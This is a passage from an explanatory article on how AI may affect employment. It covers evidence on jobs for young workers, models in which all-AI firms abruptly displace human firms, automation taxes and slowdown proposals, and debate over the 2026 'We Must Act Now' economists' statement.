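| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10 percent |

The study found no widespread job loss, but found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. For every 100 jobs young workers held in exposed occupations in 2022, they held 89 in 2026, while every 100 they held in less exposed occupations had become 110. About half of the gap (89 is 19 percent less than 110) therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

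The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened steadily. It comes from employers hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell at least as much as in other occupations, so a trigger based on layoffs or new unemployment claims would have missed the change.

AI may not be the only cause of the decline, or even the main one. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. But when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the earlier decline also reversed a pandemic boom in exposed occupations. Brookings mentions tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other possible explanations.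 Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal.

The effect is much smaller in the American Community Survey, which is national. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 2.2 percentage points in the survey, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data. The survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19 percent figure may not hold nationally.

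Call centers are a useful test because chatbots can do much of their work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call center employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. That drop reflects everything that changed after the peak, including AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that employment of young customer service representatives in the United States has fallen, while employment of older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown. In the Philippines, the industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

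Other research has found little effect on pay or employment. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who adopted chatbots with workers who did not. Only 3 to 7 percent of the time chatbots saved turned into higher pay, according to a summary in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). The Danish evidence predates AI agents, and the comparison can miss effects on both groups, such as fewer vacancies. New York State asks employers to declare whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, though companies may have reasons not to report it.

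### When all-AI firms undercut human ones

In an economic model by Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, jobs disappear gradually if firms employ people and AI together and slowly change the mix. But jobs can disappear suddenly if people and AI work in separate firms, because customers leave the human firms once the AI firms become cheaper.

The researchers illustrate this with a small economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. Firms need both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in each, which a low score in either skill pulls down sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 in both is far more competent than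 a coder or writer working alone, but less competent than the team.

Firms also differ in coordination, which determines how well they work as they grow. In a firm of m members, output per member is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1),

where L is competence and c is average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks with size, as people spend more of their time on meetings and handovers. Output per member is then highest at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best team has six people, who produce 13.8 units each.

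Now suppose firms can run any number of copies of an AI that scores 4 on both skills. Each copy costs 1, and people stop working if they earn less than 1. The AI's skills stay the same, and only its coordination improves. The table shows the formula's results at four levels of coordination.

| AI's coordination | Best size of an all-AI firm | Output per copy | Most a human team could pay each member and still match AI's costs | Coders and writers employed |
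|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.8 copies | 12.2 | 1.13 | 12 |
| 0.84 | 9.9 copies | 13.4 | 1.03 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 11.5 copies | 14.1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 copies | 15.6 | 0.88 | 0 |

All twelve people lose their jobs at a coordination of about 0.85, although AI output per copy rises only 5 percent between the second row and the third. Someone tracking employment would have had no warning, but someone tracking pay would have seen it fall toward 1 while everyone still had a job.

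In a second version of the example, AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill scores rise from 3. One firm employs people and AI together and smoothly reduces its specialists from the equivalent of 4.58 people to none. This decline could still be fast, because it is complete by the time AI's scores reach about 3.3, an improvement of only 10 percent.

Coordination has a separate threshold at 1. Above it, output per copy keeps rising as a firm grows, so one giant AI firm can take over a large enough market. Today's AI appears to be well below this level. In experiments that Imas and colleagues cite, output grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At a power of 0.6, doubling the agents raises output by about 52 percent. These results don't show how close any industry is to the point where AI firms become cheaper, because that also depends on skills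 and costs.

The job loss in the example is so abrupt partly because all the human teams have the same costs. If human firms' costs instead ranged from 20 percent below average to 20 percent above it, and AI firms' costs fell by about 5 percent a year, AI firms would take roughly eight years to undercut them all, starting with the most expensive. If AI firms' costs fell by a third each year, it would take about one year. Contracts, regulation and loyal customers would slow the change further. Imas and colleagues stress that they are describing scenarios, not making forecasts.

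Still, the model shows a gap in the argument from slow diffusion. Reorganizing an established firm takes years, but a new AI firm has no old procedures to change. It must still win customers and accept liability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention Chegg, which offered homework help, and Stack Overflow, which answers programmers' questions. Both laid off workers after customers turned to AI. Jobs and earnings also fell on freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone and so lack the advantage of a team.

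### When firms wait for a recession

Employers may also postpone job cuts that AI already allows. Reorganizing a department disrupts its work, and layoffs require severance pay, lower morale and remove experienced people. In a recession there is less work to disrupt, and a company short of money has more reason to cut jobs.

Steady AI progress can produce no layoffs for years and then many at once. Suppose AI makes 20 more office jobs unnecessary each year at a hypothetical company, and each job costs $80,000 a year. Managers will reorganize to cut these jobs only if the savings cover the cost within a year. Reorganizing would cost $10 million in lost sales when business is good, but $4 million in a slump. After three good years, cutting the 60 unnecessary jobs would save $4.8 million a year, too little to justify reorganizing. If a recession then begins, the savings exceed the cost, and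 the company cuts all 60 jobs at once.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found such a pattern in American data on routine occupations like factory and clerical work. In *The Trend Is the Cycle* (2012), they reported that essentially all the job losses in these occupations since the mid-1980s came during recessions. Routine jobs had returned when output recovered from earlier recessions, but they did not return after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009.

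Other economists dispute that technology explains this timing. Foote and Ryan (2015) found in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* that middle-skill jobs had always risen and fallen more than others, partly because construction and manufacturing employ so many middle-skill workers. Graetz and Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 countries in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* Outside the United States, in countries adopting similar technology, middle-skill employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with a lot of routine work.

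By contrast, *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) compared job advertisements across American cities. Employers raised skill requirements more where the Great Recession hit harder, and the requirements were still higher in 2015. The research as a whole makes it plausible that recessions speed up restructuring in the United States, but not that they do so everywhere.

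Ordinary turnover could keep AI-related cuts from building up. If 100 of a company's 1,000 office workers leave each year, it can eliminate 20 jobs by replacing only 80 of them. The fall in hiring of young workers suggests that some firms are already doing this. But if firms wait to cut jobs until unemployment is high, the workers they lay off lose about twice as much in later earnings as they would if unemployment were low.

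### When falling pay reduces demand

One firm can save money by replacing workers with AI. If many firms do it at once, households have less to spend and other firms sell less. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, modeled this feedback as a stress test for the economy:

1. Firms replace some of their workers, and labor's share of national income falls.
2. Households spend less, because workers spend more of their income than owners of capital do.
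3. Sales fall short of what firms expected, and their profit margins shrink.
4. Firms automate faster to cut costs, which reduces labor's share again.

New kinds of work can offset these losses. In the model, the change in labor's share equals the effect of new tasks, minus direct replacement by AI, minus the extra automation that weak sales cause. If new tasks appear quickly enough, labor's share holds steady or rises. If they don't, it may fall to a new stable level. In the worst case, AI improves so fast that the feedback between automation and weak sales dominates and labor's share collapses. Slightly faster progress could therefore turn a slow decline into a crisis.

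The model needs strong assumptions to produce that collapse. One, built into Chen's formula, is that the fractions of income spent by workers and by owners of capital add up to one. If workers spend 80 cents of each dollar of income, owners must spend only 20 cents. If labor's share then falls from 60 to 50 percent, consumption falls from 56 to 50 percent of national income, a drop of about 11 percent. If owners spent 60 cents instead, consumption would fall from 72 to 70 percent, a drop of less than 3 percent.

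The feedback also works only if weak sales surprise firms, because the model measures the pressure to automate by how far sales fall below expectations. In the model, firms that expected the decline would feel no pressure to automate faster, and real firms might respond to weak sales by postponing their spending on AI. Chen also assumes that new tasks grow more slowly than AI capability, and that AI ends up doing only about half of all tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a labor share that falls to zero. The paper's short proof does not establish the threshold for collapse either, because its formula implies that faster replacement makes the economy more stable, the opposite of what Chen writes.

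The feedback would more plausibly deepen a downturn than start one. The highest-earning fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI could affect. Layoffs in this group would reduce spending more than the same number of layoffs among low earners. But investment in data centers, government spending or lower interest rates could make up for some of the lost demand.

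### Telling slow diffusion from a delayed jump

Today's modest job losses are consistent with both a slow transition and one that is about to speed up. Other measurements could help distinguish the two.

| What to measure | If diffusion is simply slow | If a jump is building up |
|---|---|---|
| Output as firms add more AI agents | Extra agents keep adding little | Extra agents add more with each new model |
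| Pay in exposed jobs | Keeps pace with other jobs | Falls behind while employment holds steady |
| Market share of firms with few employees | Stays small | Grows quickly, especially among new firms |
| Jobs that people leave | Firms refill those that AI cannot do | Firms also refill those that AI could do |
| Exposed jobs after a recession | Return as output recovers | Do not return |

The evidence so far mostly fits slow diffusion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Among employees who stayed with the same firm, those in exposed occupations received slightly smaller raises. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that startups built around AI employ about 25 percent fewer people than other startups of the same age, but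 that figure doesn't measure how much business they are taking from established firms.

A recession would be the clearest test, but by then many of the jobs would be gone. Governments could learn more before then by collecting data that hardly anyone has now. Imas and colleagues recommend tracking how much each firm spends on AI and on payroll, and testing how output grows as a firm runs more copies of the same AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how often people let AI do high-stakes work with little supervision. Their case for slow change depends on people continuing to check that work, so a rise in unsupervised use would be an early sign that diffusion was about to speed up.

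## Slowing the change, or preparing before it is visible

If job losses came suddenly after years of calm, governments would have little time to respond. With retraining programs and unemployment benefits, governments try to keep up with change without altering its pace. They could instead slow the change, or prepare for it before it appears in the statistics.

### Why a temporary tax can help

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) explains why a country might gain by adopting a useful technology slowly at first. The technology in the model makes everyone better off in the long run, but it lowers wages in the occupations where it replaces people, and workers take years to leave those occupations. A tax on the technology keeps their wages higher in the meantime. As more of them leave, the tax helps fewer people, so the government lowers it and eventually abolishes it.

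A small tax on machines slows the change at little cost. A 5 percent tax deters only firms that expected to save less than 5 percent by buying a machine. The country loses little output when these firms keep their workers, and the government can return the revenue to households. But the cost rises faster than the tax. Doubling the tax deters about twice as many purchases, and each would have saved about twice as much on average, so the lost output roughly quadruples.

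The formula for the best tax rate has three main parts. In simplified form, for one occupation, it is

tax rate = (W / M) × G × E.

W is the total pay of the workers still in the occupation, and M is what firms spend on the technology that replaces them. G is how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person. E is the percentage by which their wage rises when firms use 1 percent less of the technology. (The full formula adds a similar term for workers whose wages the technology raises.)

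Suppose the remaining workers earn $100 billion a year, firms spend $200 billion on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 30 percent more to these workers, and E is 0.5. The best tax is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. Once half of the workers have left, the best tax falls to 3.75 percent even if nothing else changes.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the full formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985. They estimated that only 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year, while retirement and new entrants replaced another 2 percent. At that combined rate, about half of the original workers would still be in the shrinking jobs after 15 years.

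The best tax on the technology was 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, and in the version with the fastest phase-out it fell to 1 percent by 2020. Without a tax, automation left the affected workers worse off by the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their consumption, while everyone else gained 8 percent. With the tax, the affected workers gained slightly, and everyone else's gain shrank by 1 to 2 percentage points. For Chinese imports, the best tax was 5 to 10 percent during the 1990s.

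If the government could identify the people who had lost out and pay them directly, it would not need the tax. Lehr and Restrepo doubt that it can. They cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar workers lost to import competition. The tax also gives people less reason to leave a shrinking occupation, because it keeps wages there higher. When the researchers included this effect, the best tax fell to zero sooner.

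### Colombia's fast reform

President César Gaviria's government in Colombia chose to cut tariffs quickly. The average tariff on manufactured imports fell from 40 percent in 1990 to about 13 percent by 1992, and imports rose from 10 percent of national income in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that tariffs fell too fast. They calculate that tariffs should have been cut immediately to between 6 and 14 percent above their final level, then lowered slowly to between 1 and 5 percent above it by 2020. The actual speed would have been right only if about 20 percent of workers could leave the protected industries each year, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 3 percent did.

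A slower reform would have reduced the 10 to 12 percent loss for workers in those industries by 1 to 2 percentage points. But they were only 3.4 percent of the workforce, and everyone else would have given up 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the combined loss to everyone else would have been larger than the gain to these workers. The case for a slower reform therefore depends on how much more weight one gives to people who lose a great deal.

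Gaviria's government first planned a gradual reform, but changed its mind because it feared that firms would not take one seriously and that a later government might stop it halfway. An automation tax would raise a similar problem. It is supposed to end on schedule, but by then some workers and officials would depend on it, while AI companies would have been lobbying for its repeal since the first day.

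### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's argument is about fairness between those who gain and those who lose. Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* (2024) that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about equality, because firms automate too fast when displaced workers cannot borrow.

Suppose automating an office now rather than later costs a worker $10,000 this year but adds $12,000 to their income in five years, after they move to a better job. A worker who could borrow at 3 percent would accept that trade. A worker with no savings or access to credit might have to miss rent payments this year, and would rather the firm automated later. Firms compare present costs with future profits at the market interest rate, so they ignore how badly the worker needs the money now.

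In the researchers' calculations for the United States, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and reaches zero around year 25. With this tax, half of the eventual automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

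The overall gain is only 0.20 percent. An earlier draft, *Inefficient Automation* (2022), put it at about 4 percent. Such a large revision suggests that this kind of model is better evidence for the direction of policy than for the size of the benefit.

### What a tax could do about AI

A 10 percent tax may do little to slow a technology that improves quickly. In Lehr and Restrepo's calibration, automation made routine work about 30 percent cheaper over roughly 20 years. When workers in the model could save, a tax of less than 10 percent was enough to hold automation back for four or five years, giving them time to put money aside and look for other work.

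Suppose instead that the cost of having AI do a given job halves every year. With a 10 percent tax, AI would become cheaper than a person about seven weeks later than it would without the tax. A one-year delay would take a 100 percent tax, and a five-year delay would take a 3,100 percent tax. Taxes that high would also deter more useful purchases, and the lost output would be enormous.

Both models also assume that displaced workers can move to other occupations. A temporary tax makes sense if those occupations are growing and workers only need time to make the move. If AI reduced the demand for most kinds of work, the government would have no natural point at which to end the tax.

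Slowing the use of AI could also do harm in ways the models leave out. People learn how to use a new technology by using it, and what one firm learns often helps others. Lehr and Restrepo exclude this effect. A government that wanted to encourage early learning might have to subsidize AI and tax it at the same time. Customers can also buy from abroad. If the United States taxed AI in call centers, companies could move the calls to a country that did not.

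Deciding what to tax is another problem. Anthropic lists tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), computing power and revenue as possible bases for a levy on AI use. A levy on any of these would also tax uses that replace nobody. A law firm might buy one AI subscription to help its junior lawyers, then hire fewer of them the next year. An official could not tell from the bill which part of the use was automation.

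Taxing AI only in the most exposed occupations would require agreement on which those are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. The measures differed most for jobs that people often consider at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

Governments could start with the simpler step of ending tax subsidies for automation. This requires no new definition of AI, though the effect might be small. Beraja and Zorzi note that the American tax code favors automation, and that South Korea has reduced its tax credits for investment in it.

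### Who now proposes to slow automation

Bill Gates suggested a robot tax almost ten years ago, partly to delay automation and partly to pay for retraining. Interest in slowing automation grew in 2026. The second tier of Anthropic's plan applies if unemployment reaches about 10 percent. At that point, Anthropic says it would support rules that manage how fast firms displace workers. It wants the rules to cover the whole field, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

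Anthropic cites both *Optimal Gradualism* and *Inefficient Automation* in support of tax credits for firms that keep workers, which it would start much earlier than its rules on pace. The timing of those rules fits the research less well. In both models, the tax begins when the technology arrives and is close to its highest in the first decade, while most of the affected workers are still in their jobs. By the time unemployment reached 10 percent, many of the people a slower pace could have helped would already be out of work.

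Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts proposals into four groups: "brakes" on automation, "steers" toward safer occupations and better uses of AI, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. Brakes are meant to slow the replacement of workers without discouraging firms from using AI in other ways.

Several states already have laws of this kind. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A 2024 California law requires human judgment in sensitive decisions such as health insurance claims, and a politically diverse group of states has passed similar laws. Other bills would require employers to assess the effect on jobs before introducing a new system.

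These laws differ from the tax the economists recommend. Legislators wrote many of them mainly to protect patients and consumers, and a ban without an end date does not phase out as workers move to other jobs. A ban also raises no revenue, but unlike a modest tax, it still works when AI becomes very cheap.

### Slower adoption or slower development

People who worry about dangerous AI have also asked for a slower pace, usually in the development of new models. An open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute organized the statement, told TIME that regulation was necessary because companies in America and China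 were competing to build superintelligence first.

By late 2026 some proposals were less absolute. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and Amodei's plan would limit how far AI may speed up its own development.

Limiting development and limiting adoption would have quite different effects:

| | Tax on replacing workers with AI | Limit on building more capable AI |
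|---|---|---|
| Jobs that existing AI can already do | Protects them for a time | Has little effect |
| A dangerous model still inside a company | Has little effect | May prevent or delay it |
| When to end it | As displaced workers find other work | When safeguards are good enough |
| Who must take part | One country can act alone on services that customers cannot buy abroad | All the leading developers |

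If developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, firms would still spend years reorganizing around the AI they already had, and some would cut jobs. A pause in development would therefore do little for workers at first, though it would limit how many occupations AI could eventually automate. A tax on AI adoption would not have prevented the accidents of July 2026, because they happened while researchers were testing models.

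The economic research supports slowing adoption much more than slowing development. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that if automation technology had improved at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax on automation in place. A tax raises money and leaves the better machine available to firms that gain a lot from it, while slower invention does neither. But their model contains no technology that could cause a disaster, so the result doesn't show whether a pause would be worthwhile on safety grounds, and supporters of a pause have to defend it by the danger it would avert.

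A tax on computing power would affect both adoption and development, since companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them. A modest tax would have little effect on development. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers would make up for a 10 percent tax in about a month. A strict limit on computing power could slow both adoption and development, but it would block harmless uses, such as a hospital running a safe model, as readily as the training of dangerous models.

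Either kind of slowdown could also end abruptly. Firms that had postponed automation because of a tax might all automate when it expired, and developers could end a pause with more chips than they had when it began. Ending the tax or pause in steps would reduce that risk.

### "We Must Act Now"

Preparing early does not require slowing the change. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for preparation in a four-sentence appeal to economists, policymakers and technology leaders. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organizers. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported almost 2,000 signatures two days later. The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right and, according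 to Lichtenberg, included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to the statement, AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a "vastly shorter time frame". Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, said in the press release that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI might give them only a few years.

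The claim about time contradicts the gradual-change premise, but "may" and "could" make it hard to test. The signers did not give a probability or say how much change would count as a transformation. Many economists were less worried about jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey from a month earlier, in which half of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs. The two views are compatible, because millions of workers could lose their jobs even if employers created as many new ones.

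The critics objected mostly to the last part of the statement, which calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people. The economics writer Noah Smith explains in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that he refused to sign because the text names no policies. He argues that nobody can know in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them, so experts who tried to steer AI would reward and punish projects almost at random. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement, replied that companies are already steering AI toward replacing people.

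Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he doubts that AI will transform the economy by 2030 and objects to creating new institutions to address effects nobody has measured. He proposes a different ending for the letter, in which leaders build the ability "to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever happens. One reader answered that institutions may not be able to catch a system that moves faster than they can understand it. Another pointed out that after more than a decade, Congress had still not acted on the harm social media does to children.

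Smith and McAfee make a good case against steering but a weaker one against preparing. A state can replace its unemployment software without predicting which occupations AI will affect, and McAfee's own version would require such work before any emergency. Smith also points out that employment rates for young and middle-aged adults are about the same as before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that AI has not yet caused widespread job loss, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because employment could also hold steady just before a sudden fall.

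### When early preparation is worth its cost

Suppose that preparing for abrupt change costs 10 and would avert a loss of 200 if the change came. (The units could be billions of dollars.) Preparation is worthwhile if

p × 200 > 10,

where p is the chance of abrupt change. It pays if p is more than 5 percent. Someone who thinks gradual change is 90 percent likely should therefore still pay for it.

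The calculation assumes that a government that waits will be caught unprepared. Suppose instead that it has a 70 percent chance of getting a clear warning in time, and could then prepare for the same cost of 10. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 200), or 67p, so preparing now is better only if p is above about 15 percent. Much of the disagreement over acting early may be about how likely a timely warning is. If preparation takes three years and the warning comes one year ahead, the government gains nothing by waiting for it.

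The sum also ignores what the preparation does if change turns out to be slow. Some measures are useful anyway, and others do harm. If H is the harm in a slow transition, preparation pays when

p > (10 + H) / (200 + H).

A benefit counts as a negative H. The figures in the table are invented, and each measure costs 10 and averts 200.

| Measure | Effect if change is slow | Chance of abrupt change at which it pays |
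|---|---|---|
| New software that pays unemployment benefits faster | Gain of 6 | 2 percent |
| An emergency plan that nobody uses | None | 5 percent |
| A public alarm that makes later warnings less credible | Loss of 10 | 10 percent |
| Restrictions that keep useful AI off the market | Loss of 40 | 21 percent |

So people who disagree about the pace of AI could agree on the software but not on the restrictions. Someone who puts the chance of abrupt change at 8 percent should support the first two measures and oppose the others.

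### The cost of false alarms

Warnings about unlikely events usually look wrong afterward, even when they were sensible. Suppose experts correctly judge that abrupt change has a 10 percent chance of happening in any given year. There is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that they would warn about it for five years without it happening.

The public may then stop listening. McAfee asks how many signers of the 2023 letter still think a pause would have been a good idea. The question is fair, but the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the risk was negligible, since most 10 percent risks do not come true. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, by contrast, rested on a confident prediction that turned out to be false, and people who followed it would have made a shortage worse.

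Experts can protect their credibility by saying how likely they think an event is by a given date and what would change their minds. "We Must Act Now" gives a ten-year period but no probability. If AI has transformed nothing by 2036, the signers can say they only warned of a possibility, and their critics can call the warning a false alarm.

Measures that harm a slow transition do the most damage when legislators cannot easily repeal them. A ban on using AI in place of a therapist might protect patients from a bad product in 2026 but keep a good one from people in remote areas in 2030. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the evidence. An automation tax is harder to time, because it helps most at the start, when the government has the least evidence that workers need it. A legislature could define the tax base and start collecting data on AI use now, while leaving the rate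 at zero. If job losses then accelerated, it could raise the rate within weeks because it would already have decided what to tax.
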